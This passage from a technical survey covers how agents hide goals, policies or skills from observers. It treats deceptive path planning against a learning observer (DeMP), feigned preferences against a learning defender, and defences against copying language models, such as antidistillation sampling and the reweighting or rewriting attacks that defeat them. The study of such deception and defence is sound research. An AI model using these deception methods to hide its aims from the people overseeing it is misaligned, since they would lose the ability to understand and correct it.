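As with MEIR, the rangers can make the poachers watch for longer only by giving up reward. Halving their bias towards the valuable valley roughly quadruples the number of patrols the poachers need to watch, but it also halves what the rangers gain over patrolling at random. At 0.55, they keep only a tenth of that gain.

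To stay hidden for $N$ mornings, the rangers must shrink their bias in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so their total gain can grow only in proportion to $\sqrt N$. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015) studies repeated games that would be fair if the informed player forgot the secret. Using the secret reveals it, and with finitely many actions and secrets the total gain from it also grows no faster than $\sqrt N$. Sometimes the total stays bounded however long the game lasts, as when a trader with inside information must change the price by at least one currency unit at a time and so reveals the information quickly.

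Poachers take much longer to become fairly sure than to go from fairly sure to almost certain. They need at most about 460 more patrols to reduce their error from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, because the error declines exponentially with the number of patrols. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2024) proves that the same exponential decline holds for a broad class of leakage measures, including mutual information. The rate is the *Chernoff information*, which for the rangers equals $-\ln\rho$. With more than two secrets, the pair that is hardest to tell apart sets the rate.

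More observations never reduce leakage on average, but they can in a particular case. In Taylor and colleagues' example, a survey reverses each answer with probability one sixth. Someone who sees one "no" is five sixths sure that the true answer is "no". If a second, independently altered copy of the same answer reads "yes", they are back to even odds.

### When repetition adds nothing

If the rangers split their mornings evenly whichever valley is valuable, $\rho$ is 1 and an observer can't learn which valley it is by watching more patrols. When pooling is perfect, an observer who can set up situations and watch the response can't learn the secret either. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, consider observers who choose each query based on earlier answers. With unlimited queries, the most they can learn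 depends only on which secrets produce the same distribution of answers to every query. An observer who fixes all the queries in advance can learn just as much, but may need up to $k$ times as many queries, where $k$ is the number of different queries available. The result assumes that the answers are independent given the secret and the queries.

The poachers' figure of 780 patrols also depends on the patrols being independent. If the rangers toss their weighted coin only once and then visit the same valley every morning, the poachers are 55 per cent sure after one patrol and no surer after a thousand, because the later patrols only repeat the first draw. The reward noise that Benvenuti and colleagues draw once works in the same way. With a single toss, however, the rangers have a 45 per cent chance of guarding the empty valley permanently.

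A defence that is secure when used once may not be secure when the agent uses it repeatedly to hide the same secret. The planner of Kulkarni and colleagues draws $k$ goals, including the real one, and plans for one of them at random. With five candidates and $k = 3$, it plans for the real goal one time in three and for each of the others one time in six. An observer who can tell which goal it planned for is right a third of the time after one plan, as proved. If the goal stays the same and the planner draws a new group each time, the observer can gradually identify the real goal because the planner chooses it most often. Summing the Bhattacharyya bound over all pairs of goals shows that 183 plans are enough to bring the observer's error below 1 per cent. Using fixed groups of goals would avoid this.

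An agent can also deceive an observer who watches many times by consistently imitating a different agent. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that amounts to a thief who values two targets at 3 and 1, and a planner with one guard. The planner tries different ways of dividing the guard's time and learns from the thief's responses. If the thief responds honestly, the planner learns to guard the first target three quarters of the time, and the thief gets 0.75 on average. If the thief always acts as though both targets were worth 1, the planner divides the guard's time equally, and the thief attacks the first target and gets 1.5 on average. More watching can't expose the imitation, because a thief who really valued both targets at 1 would behave identically.

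The planner can still make deception unprofitable. Suppose that when a thief appears to value the targets equally, the planner guards the second one 49 per cent of the time instead of 50. A thief who really valued them equally would now attack the second target, so an imitator has to do the same. The imitator then gets about 0.5, less than it would get by acting honestly. An observer who expects deception can therefore sometimes discourage it without being able to detect it.

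### Policies that are hard to estimate

If pooling reduces the agent's performance too much, the agent can still make each observation less informative and give the observer fewer of them. *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2018) does this for an agent that must reach a target with at least a given probability. The secret is the agent's policy, expressed as its probabilities of moving from each state to the next.

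They measure leakage with *Fisher information*, which describes how sharply data identify an unknown number. For an event with probability $p$, one observation has Fisher information

$$I(p) = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

The Fisher information $I$ from one observation is smallest, at 4, when $p$ is one half. By the *Cramér–Rao bound*, any estimate that is correct on average has a variance of at least $1/(nI)$ after $n$ independent observations. If the rangers visit the valuable valley with probability 0.55, the standard error after 780 patrols is about 0.018, which is small compared with the 0.10 gap between the two probabilities the poachers want to tell apart.

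Fisher information also explains the earlier calculation. When two secrets lead to probabilities that differ by a small amount $d$, the Bhattacharyya measure $-\ln\rho$ is approximately $I d^2/8$. With $I = 4$ and $d = 0.1$, this gives 0.005. Jolad and colleagues prove the general link between Fisher information and the curvature of measures of this kind. The rangers cannot lower $I$ below 4, so they can make each patrol less revealing only by reducing $d$, which means behaving more similarly under the two secrets.

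For a state $s$ with several possible successors, Karabag and colleagues define the *transition information* as

$$\iota_s = \frac{1}{\sum_{q} P_{s,q}\,(1-P_{s,q})},$$

where $P_{s,q}$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $q$. Two equally likely successors give a value of 2, a split of 90 to 10 gives 5.6, and a certain move gives infinity. The agent minimises the expected total along its path. This is a convex problem, so standard software can find the best policy.

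If the agent expects to visit state $s$ a total of $x_s$ times, and reaches it at least once with probability $P_{\text{reach}}$, the observer's mean squared error for that state satisfies

$$\sigma_s \ge \frac{P_{\text{reach}}^2}{x_s\,\iota_s}.$$

If an agent is certain to reach a square, visits it ten times on average and is equally likely to leave in either of two directions, the observer's error is at least 0.05. This bound applies only to estimates that are correct on average.

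More randomness can reduce this protection. Karabag and colleagues compared their policy with policies that maximise the entropy of the whole path on an 11 × 11 grid, with limits of 15, 60 and 120 on the expected time spent moving. At the limit of 15, the policies behaved similarly. At the higher limits, the maximum-entropy agent wandered more to make its path less predictable. Each move revealed less about the policy, but the observer saw enough moves to estimate it anyway.

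A policy can also be hard to estimate in detail but predictable overall. In another experiment, the agent crossed four regions joined by bridges. Its individual moves were random, but it always left a region by the same bridge. When Karabag and colleagues added a penalty for predictable exits, the agent varied its bridges, but the expected number of observed moves rose from 82 to 98.

The observer in this analysis knows only the moves it sees. An observer who also knows the map, the target and the required probability could solve the same convex problem and calculate the policy without watching. If the target is secret, they could do this for every candidate target. The error bound therefore protects the agent only against observers who have to learn the policy by watching.

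The method also assumes that the agent never changes its policy. Karabag and colleagues suggest that an agent could deceive better by taking its own past moves into account and changing its policy as it goes.

### An observer that learns after every journey

Cao and colleagues tested an agent that does change its policy against an observer that learns. Their maps are grids of 49 × 49 and 100 × 100 squares with five candidate goals. The observer is a neural network that takes the agent's positions in order as input and gives each goal a probability. Before the experiment, they trained it on the paths of an honest agent that always takes the shortest route.

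The agent and observer then interact for 400 episodes. In each episode, the observer sees the first 40 to 60 per cent of the path and predicts the goal. Afterwards the agent receives the predicted probabilities, while the observer receives the complete path and the true goal and updates its network once. Cao and colleagues repeated the whole series with 100 random seeds.

The study compared five agents: an honest one, the ambiguity model, DEAM, a reactive agent that changes its policy after every episode, and the study's own method, *Deceptive Meta Planning* (DeMP). The reactive agent and DeMP both earn less for reaching the goal if the observer predicted it. DeMP's objective also includes a term that pulls the observer's prediction towards an even split between the five goals.

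The reactive agent has a built-in delay. It adapts to the observer it has just met, but the observer updates before they meet again. DeMP tries to compensate with *meta-learning*, which here means learning a starting policy from which later adjustments work well. It begins with policy parameters $\theta^{(0)}$, makes an ordinary update after each of $M$ episodes to reach $\theta^{(M)}$, and then changes the starting point:

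$$\theta^{(0)} \leftarrow \theta^{(0)} - \beta\,\nabla_{\theta^{(0)}}\,\mathcal{L}^{(M)}\big(\theta^{(M)}\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}^{(M)}$ measures how badly the adjusted policy does against the observer at that point. The main experiments used $M = 2$.

The ambiguity model did relatively well at first because the observer had seen only honest paths. But it took much the same route every time, and the observer learned to associate that route with the goal. All four baselines became less deceptive over the series, and by the last episode the observer recognised their goals early in the path. DeMP kept the probability of the true goal lowest throughout, on both sizes of map. It also stayed deceptive for more of the path, as measured by Masters and Sardina's last deceptive point. Its paths were slightly longer than the baselines' and became more varied over the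 series.

DeMP's performance depended on $M$, the number of episodes between meta-updates. With $M = 1$, it declined over time much as the reactive agent's did. Intermediate values gave the steadiest results, while very large ones made DeMP slow to adapt and slightly less deceptive.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the deception prevented capture. They took the agents and observers from after 50, 200 and 400 episodes and added pirates like Lewis and Miller's, guided by the observer's predictions. They ran 100 trials of each combination. DeMP had the lowest capture rate at every stage. The rate rose over time for every method, but most slowly for DeMP.

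### What DeMP's success depends on

It isn't clear whether the true goal changes between episodes. According to the description of the maps, a new goal is drawn at the start of every episode, but one pair of goal and starting point is also drawn at the start of each experiment. The policy's only input is the agent's position, so a single policy could not head for different goals in different episodes. A fixed goal therefore seems more likely.

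If the goal was fixed, the observer did not need to read the path. It learned the true goal after the first episode, so it could have repeated that answer and been right in the other 399. The neural observer's failure to do this against DeMP would then reflect its slow learning more than the deception, since it made only one update per episode, using only the latest path.

If the goal did change, the experiment is a better test of deception, because past goals would help the observer only by teaching it how the agent's paths relate to its goals. Running the experiment with a new goal in each episode, and including an observer that only counts past goals, would settle the question.

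DeMP also relies on seeing the observer's predicted probabilities, which a convoy would be unlikely to learn from an ambusher after each journey. The convoy might discover where the ambusher waited, but this reveals only the ambusher's best guess, not how confident it was. Cao and colleagues did not test DeMP with such limited feedback.

The explanation that DeMP anticipates the observer's learning is also doubtful. Cao and colleagues prove that the full meta-gradient contains a term for how the agent's path will change the observer's network. Calculating that term requires knowing how the observer learns, but the agent sees only the observer's predictions. Their experiments used a simpler gradient that leaves out the second-order terms the proof relies on. DeMP might have done well simply because its routes kept changing. None of the baselines chose a new route at random each time, so the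 experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

An agent that anticipated the observer's learning would depend on an accurate model of how the observer learns. *COLA* (2022) describes this problem in LOLA, a method in which one learning agent predicts another's next update. LOLA assumes that the opponent takes a simple step to improve its own result, so it is inconsistent when the opponent learns in any other way.

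### What an observer who knew DeMP could change

An observer who knew the algorithm could lie by training two networks, sending the agent the predictions of one and using the other to make decisions. The agent would then learn to fool the first network instead of the second, although the second might make some of the same mistakes. Cao and colleagues' proof that DeMP pursues the right objective assumes that a lower reported probability always means a lower real belief, and this observer would violate that assumption.

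The observer could also retrain on all past paths after every episode instead of adjusting to the latest one, so that learning a new route would not overwrite what it had learned from old ones. With a copy of DeMP, it could train beforehand on simulated series for each of the five goals rather than start with honest paths.

DeMP has no built-in protection against this. Its objective measures deception only by the predictions of the observer it is facing, and does not require the agent to behave alike under different goals. If DeMP reliably pushed the true goal below the other four in the reported predictions, an informed observer could even identify it by running the original network and choosing the goal rated least likely.

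## Filtering defences against copying a policy

An agent can sometimes hide its goal or reward function by behaving the same way whatever that goal or reward function is. A skill is harder to hide, because a competitor wants to copy the behaviour itself. Defences against copying therefore aim to make recorded behaviour poor training data while still letting the agent do its job.

The simplest way to copy a policy is *behavioural cloning*. The observer records the agent's state-action pairs and fits a policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. With few states and plenty of data, this amounts to counting how often the agent took each action in each state and having the clone act with the same frequencies.

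### An ensemble meant to spoil the clone

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, try to defeat cloning with several expert policies. Before each journey the agent privately draws one expert and follows it to the end. The observer's records do not show which expert was acting, so the clone blends them:

$$\pi_o(a \mid s) = \sum_i P(i \mid s)\,\pi_i(a \mid s),$$

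where $P(i \mid s)$ is the share of recorded visits to state $s$ that came from expert $i$. The training procedure looks for experts that do well separately and badly when blended. It maximises

$$J = R_{\text{ensemble}} - \beta\,R_{\text{clone}},$$

where $R$ is the expected return and $\beta$ sets how much the clone's failure counts.

In the experiment, the agent starts on a random square of a 10 × 10 grid and loses one point per step until it reaches the top left corner. An ensemble of two experts trained this way earned −16.2 on average, compared with −9 for an optimal agent. A clone trained on a million of the ensemble's recorded steps earned −44.3. Ordinary policies about as good as the ensemble gave no protection, since their clone did as well as they did. Zhan and colleagues describe the ensemble's demonstrations as "guaranteed to be useless" to an outside observer.

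### The return an imitator can always reach

That guarantee conflicts with a basic fact about occupancy measures. Every policy's occupancy measure $\rho$ satisfies a balance equation for each state,

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} \rho(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a'),$$

where $\mu$ is the starting distribution. In words, the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. The equation is linear, so the average of the experts' occupancy measures satisfies it too.

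Now let the observer compute action frequencies from that average:

$$\pi_o(a \mid s) = \frac{\bar\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\bar\rho(s,a')}.$$

For a given policy, the balance equations have only one solution, so the clone's occupancy measure is $\bar\rho$. Because the return depends only on the occupancy measure, the clone earns exactly the ensemble's average return.

Blending does less harm than it seems to, as a small example shows. A robot must leave a row of three rooms with an exit at each end, and it starts in either end room with equal probability. One expert always leaves by the east exit and the other by the west exit. Each takes one step if it starts at its own exit and three if it starts at the other end, for an average of two. A clone trained on both can go back and forth, because it turns east or west at random in the middle room. But two thirds of the recorded visits to each end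 room come from the expert that leaves there, so the clone leaves an end room at once with probability $\tfrac23$. Its expected number of steps $t$ satisfies $t = 1 + \tfrac13(1+t)$, so it also takes two steps on average.

The clone's behaviour depends on how the observer weights the experts. An observer who gave both experts equal weight in every room, ignoring how often each expert visits it, would get a clone that takes three steps. When later rewards count for less, the observer should discount later records in the same way, which plain behavioural cloning does not do.

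If the clone has the right weights, $J$ reduces to $(1-\beta)\,R_{\text{ensemble}}$. At $\beta = 0.6$, the value Zhan and colleagues illustrate, the best ensemble would then be a set of optimal policies, which would give no protection.

The gap of 28 points must therefore come from something other than blending, likely the treatment of journeys that never end. Zhan and colleagues cap journeys at 100 steps, and their experts learned to stand still on two squares beside the goal. A stalled expert can waste at most 100 of the ensemble's steps, but it fills the records with instructions to stand still, which can hold up a clone that passes through the same square.

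An observer can filter those records out by keeping only the journeys that reached the goal. Moves on this grid always have the intended effect, so the balance equations hold for the recorded counts themselves. A clone fitted to any set of completed journeys therefore takes, on average, exactly as long as those journeys did, if it starts from each square as often as they did. The observer can improve on the ensemble by keeping only the shorter completed journeys.

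### Sorting the demonstrations by source

An informed observer knows that one expert controls each whole journey, and can use the early moves to work out which. In the three rooms, a robot that starts in the west room and walks away from the exit must be following the eastern expert. Once the observer has separated the records by expert, they can copy the western expert in the west room and the eastern expert in the east room. That copy always leaves in one step, twice as fast as the agent.

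Even without choosing between the experts, an observer with memory can replace $P(i \mid s)$ with the probability of each expert given the whole journey so far. The resulting clone produces every journey with the same probability as the ensemble.

Zhan and colleagues assume an observer who chooses actions from the current state alone. They also exclude inverse reinforcement learning and other methods that need trial runs in the environment. In a preliminary test, they trained an ensemble against an observer with a recurrent neural network, which can remember earlier moves. The resulting experts performed either optimally or very poorly, and in both cases the clone performed about as well as the experts. Zhan and colleagues accept that an observer with a rich enough model should be able to imitate any policy.

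### Copying a language model

A language model is also a policy, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. *Distillation* trains one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. Here the agent owns the teacher and the observer trains the student. The most valuable outputs are often *reasoning traces*, the written steps that lead to an answer.

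Savani, Trockman and colleagues introduced *antidistillation sampling* in 2025 to spoil these traces. The agent uses a small *proxy* student as a stand-in for the observer's model, which it cannot see. For each possible next token, the method estimates how much one training step on that token would damage the proxy. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, write the rule as

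$$\tilde p(x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(x) + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\Big), \qquad \Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta + \xi\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big) - \ell(\theta).$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's distribution over the next token and $\tau$ is its sampling temperature. The proxy has parameters $\theta$ and assigns token $x$ the probability $p_\theta(x)$. Its error on a chosen task is $\ell$, and $\xi$ is a small step size. Tokens that would raise the proxy's error become more likely, by an amount that $\lambda$ controls. The teacher can still reach the right answer, but through steps that make poor training data for the student.

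The result about imitators also limits this defence. A language model's state contains everything written so far, so a student has the memory that Zhan and colleagues' observer lacked. A student that learned the spoiled distribution perfectly would be as accurate as the defended teacher. Antidistillation can therefore work only by making the teacher harder to copy for a student of limited size with a limited number of traces.

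### The Distillation Game

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) models a student that picks out the useful traces. Let $v(x,y)$ be the value of output $y$ to prompt $x$ as training material. The teacher has an original distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and releases a modified one, $\pi_{\text{rel}}$. The student weights the released traces unequally, so it effectively trains on a third distribution, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$.

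Two budgets limit the players, both measured by *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The teacher's budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ may move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that honest users still get good answers. The student's budget $\rho$ limits how far $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ may move from $\pi_{\text{rel}}$. A student with $\rho = 0$ trains on everything equally, as a naive observer would. The game is

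$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big],$$

with the expectation taken over the student's distribution.

To find the student's best response, put a price $1/\eta$ on divergence and maximise

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{eff}}(y)\,v(y) - \frac1\eta \sum_y \pi_{\text{eff}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{eff}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{rel}}(y)}.$$

At the optimum, $\log(\pi_{\text{eff}}/\pi_{\text{rel}})$ must equal $\eta v$ plus a constant. The teacher's response to a fixed student has the same form with the opposite sign:

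$$\pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}\,e^{\eta v}, \qquad \pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda v}.$$

Larger budgets allow larger values of $\eta$ and $\lambda$. Antidistillation sampling approximates the teacher's rule when $v$ measures how much a training step on the trace would reduce the student's error.

Substituting the second rule into the first gives $\pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(\eta-\lambda)v}$. A student that assigns each trace the same value as the teacher does can therefore cancel the defence by setting $\eta = \lambda$. Suppose half the original traces are useful, with a value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0. A teacher with $\lambda = \ln 4$ cuts the useful share to 20 per cent. A student with $\eta = \ln 4$ gives each useful trace four times the weight, which restores the even split. The student cannot restore the lost variety,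 because reweighting creates no new traces, and in practice its estimate of $v$ will differ from the teacher's.

### What reweighting recovers

The attack is a small change to ordinary training. At each step, the student computes the direction in which to move its parameters to do better on a separate set of problems. It then weights each trace in the current batch in proportion to $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is how far training on that trace would move the parameters in that direction. A trace that ends in one repeated word gets little weight.

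Allouah and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen proxy and a Llama student with 3 billion each. They tested on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. They also tested another defence of their own, *product of experts*, which needs less computation. Accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Test | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Naive student | Reweighting student | Time to generate |
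|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

Against antidistillation sampling, reweighting raised the student's accuracy by 50 per cent in relative terms on both tests. It made almost no difference without a defence, so the gain comes from undoing the defence's damage rather than from better training in general. In the naive test on GSM8K, the defence appears to lower the student's accuracy by 23 points. When the student uses reweighting, the defence lowers its accuracy by about 5 points, roughly as much as it lowers the teacher's.

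Product of experts uses a simpler measure of value, the logarithm of the teacher's probability for an output minus the logarithm of the proxy's. Outputs that the teacher finds much more likely than the proxy does are probably the ones that would teach it something. Putting this value into the teacher's rule gives

$$\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{proxy}}^{\,\lambda}.$$

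In practice the method applies this token by token. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.8, the proxy gives it 0.2, and only one other token is possible, then at $\lambda = 0.65$ (the GSM8K setting) the released probability is about 0.4. This makes the teacher's output more like that of the student the method is meant to hinder. The method takes little compute because it needs only the proxy's probabilities, not gradients. An automated judge found its traces easier to check than those from antidistillation sampling.

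Reweighting raised the student's accuracy against the product-of-experts defence by 26 per cent on GSM8K and 44 per cent on MATH. The MATH figure is uncertain because the naive student's average over three runs has a standard error of 2.9 points. An informed observer with a copy of the proxy and a good model of the released text could also attack this defence more directly, by dividing out the proxy's contribution to estimate the teacher's original probabilities. This would take a lot of data, because errors in the log probabilities would grow almost threefold at $\lambda = 0.65$.

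These figures are lower bounds on what the defended traces leak. The student in the experiment asked no further questions, chose no prompts and rewrote nothing. An observer who can do those things can also reweight, so their best attack recovers at least as much. Allouah and colleagues note that concurrent work by Libon and colleagues found that assessments of antidistillation sampling also depend on how many queries the observer can make and how much data they can obtain.

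### What a test on naive copiers can show

Most evaluations of these defences have used a student that trains on whatever it receives. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine defence settings using such a student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. Without a defence, the student solved 67.8 per cent of 500 MATH problems. With paraphrasing at three different strengths, it solved between 63.4 and 69.4 per cent, scoring highest at the greatest strength. When 30 per cent of the teacher's answers were replaced with plausible wrong ones, it solved 66.6 per cent.

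Defences that fail against naive copying, as these did, also fail against stronger observers, who can choose to copy naively too, but a defence that works against naive copying may not work against them. The only large effect came from removing the reasoning and returning just the answer, which cut the student's score to 31.4 per cent. Jiang points out that an observer might recover some of this loss by training the student to produce its own reasoning and checking it against the teacher's answers. The defence also lowered the teacher's own score from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent, and it did not reduce the student's ability to write code.

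Designers of newer methods still assume the same observer. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, attach a small trained component to the teacher, so the defence needs no proxy once the model is in use. They defend against a student that learns by ordinary next-token prediction. Allouah and colleagues list four other recent defences whose designers had not tested them against a student that reweights.

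### Defences that are hard to notice

If an observer filters out damaged text, the agent might damage its text less. Hartman and colleagues measured how conspicuous antidistillation sampling is on 2,470 MATH problems. At the strength they chose, 41 per cent of the tokens were back-to-back repetition, and 88 per cent of the traces reached the length limit before giving an answer.

An alternative, *thought anchor removal*, deletes sentences from a finished trace. A thought anchor is a sentence that strongly influences the reasoning after it. The method finds anchors by measuring how much attention the model pays to each sentence when processing much later parts of the trace. It first deletes expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", and then deletes plans and self-checks. It always keeps the final answer, so the teacher's accuracy does not change.

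How noticeable the filtering is depends on the measure used. With ten sentences removed, fewer than 1 per cent of the MATH traces were degenerate, compared with 60 per cent under antidistillation sampling. But their *perplexity*, a measure of how badly another language model predicts the text, was 46 per cent above that of the original traces, while antidistillation sampling raised it by only 7 per cent. On GSM8K, removing ten sentences multiplied the perplexity by 2.5.

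Hartman and colleagues also prove a limit on detectability. If each token depends only on the previous $m$ tokens, and every token always has a probability of at least $q$, then after $k$ separate deletions the KL divergence from clean text of the same length is at most $k\,m\ln(1/q)$. This bound is too loose to be reassuring. With $m = 100$ and $q = 0.001$, it allows up to 691 nats per deletion, whereas a divergence of a few nats can already make detection easy. The comparison with text of the same length also leaves out the most obvious clue, that the traces are shorter.

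An observer could then ask each question four times and keep one response. The student had 1 billion parameters, and the figures are its accuracy on MATH when prompted to give a final answer.

| Observer's method | Thought anchor removal (%) | Antidistillation sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one response | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| Keep the longest correct response | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| Select to suit the defence and delete repetition | 9.0 | 10.5 |

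Hartman and colleagues conclude that their method is robust and that antidistillation sampling is fragile. The attacks undid much of antidistillation sampling's effect, but the student still learned slightly less under it than under thought anchor removal. The 9.0 per cent figure does not count in the defence's favour either, because an observer who saw that filtering made things worse would stop filtering. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

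More importantly, neither attack includes a step to replace what the defence removed. An informed observer knows that plans and self-checks are missing and could ask another language model to write them back in. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, the observer would not need to do this, because thought anchor removal did not lower the students' accuracy.

### Cleaning the text by rewriting it

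Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested rewriting against their own defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap*. The defence changes the style of the teacher model's reasoning by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations as it writes. There are four styles: terse notes, a digression on an unrelated topic, a false start that the model then corrects, and dense jargon. The defence selects a style using a keyed hash of the request's details, so an observer can't predict which style will come next. Only accounts that a separate detector has flagged get the altered text.

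Students trained on the altered traces did 9 to 11 per cent worse on GSM8K for three of the four models tested, and 6 to 12 per cent worse on MATH for all four. Digressions alone cut one student's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 32 per cent.

In the first rewriting test, the observer passed the traces through DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model that changes words and reorders sentences. Students trained on the result remained weak. In the second test, the observer instructed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general language model of modest size, to keep every fact, calculation and answer, cut anything irrelevant, and write in a plain, consistent tone. The rewritten traces were easy to learn from again. Traces that had contained digressions, false starts and jargon even became better training material than the terse notes, because they were long and contained more detail once the clutter was gone.

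The observer in the second test broke the defence without knowing what the styles were. The hash key is a secret that Carlini and colleagues would accept, because it is easy to replace and querying the system does not reveal it. But the key protects only the choice of style, and a rewriter can remove the style without knowing which one was used.

Jiang's paraphrasing result helps to explain why. Rewording correct answers barely reduced what a student could learn from them. If a defence leaves the facts, the steps and the answer in a trace intact, an observer can therefore reword the trace to remove the disguise and lose little of its value.

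The detector is another weak point. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered half of the training traces, the student did about as well as it would have without the defence. The damage became pronounced only when they altered three quarters of the traces. An observer who spread the questions over many accounts and got half of them past the detector would not need to rewrite anything.

### Limits on recovering the original output

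Rewriting works on text because the text still contains the useful content. An agent could instead destroy part of the information. Researchers have studied this for classifiers, which return a probability for each class. In *model extraction*, an observer sends a classifier many inputs and trains a copy on the resulting probabilities.

*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers an observer who knows the defence and applies a *recovery function* $R$ to a falsified output to try to reconstruct the true one. The observer can send any input and sees the full list of probabilities, but does not know the classifier's architecture or parameters and has no access to its training data.

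QUEEN tracks how much of each class a user's queries have covered, giving most weight to inputs typical of the class. Past a threshold, it falsifies the answers to further sensitive queries. It trains several *shadow models* to imitate what a copy might currently predict, averages the predictions of a random selection to get $\hat y'$, and aims to return

$$\tilde y = 2\hat y' - \hat y,$$

where $\hat y$ is the true output. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the shadow models give it 0.6. QUEEN returns 0.3. A copy that currently says 0.6 should move up by 0.3, but the false answer pushes it down by the same amount.

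An observer who knew the shadow models' average could undo this exactly, since $2 \times 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.9$. But if the shadow models gave "cat" only 0.4, the formula would give −0.1, which is not a probability. QUEEN then returns the valid answer that points most nearly in the same direction. With two classes, that answer gives "cat" a probability of 0. QUEEN would also return 0 if the true probability were 0.8 or 1, so an observer who sees 0 cannot tell whether the true probability was 0.8, 0.9 or 1.

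Chen and colleagues state a theorem, which they credit to earlier work, that limits how close any recovery function can come to the original predictions. The basic reason for such limits is simple. If two true outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ lead to the same released output $\tilde y$, then by the triangle inequality

$$\max\big(\lVert R(\tilde y) - y_1\rVert,\ \lVert R(\tilde y) - y_2\rVert\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\lVert y_1 - y_2\rVert.$$

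If the true probability could be either 0.8 or 1, any single estimate is wrong by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases. This holds for every recovery function, for the same reason as the data-processing inequality, but only if the observer has no other information about the true output, such as an unfalsified answer to a second query with nearly the same input.

QUEEN also gives a formula for how many sensitive queries it can safely answer honestly, $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is an error rate and $\delta$ a probability of failure. With both at 0.05, that is 737 queries. The formula has the same form as Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a number of examples sufficient to estimate an error rate to within $\epsilon$. This does not imply that a copy trained on fewer examples must be bad, and on an easy task a few dozen might be enough.

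Limiting how well an observer can recover the original probabilities also protects less than it appears to, because a copy can work well without them. For inputs that are not typical of their class, QUEEN distorts the probabilities, but not enough to change the most likely class. An observer who knows the defence can discard those probabilities and train on the class labels, which still match the classifier's original predictions.
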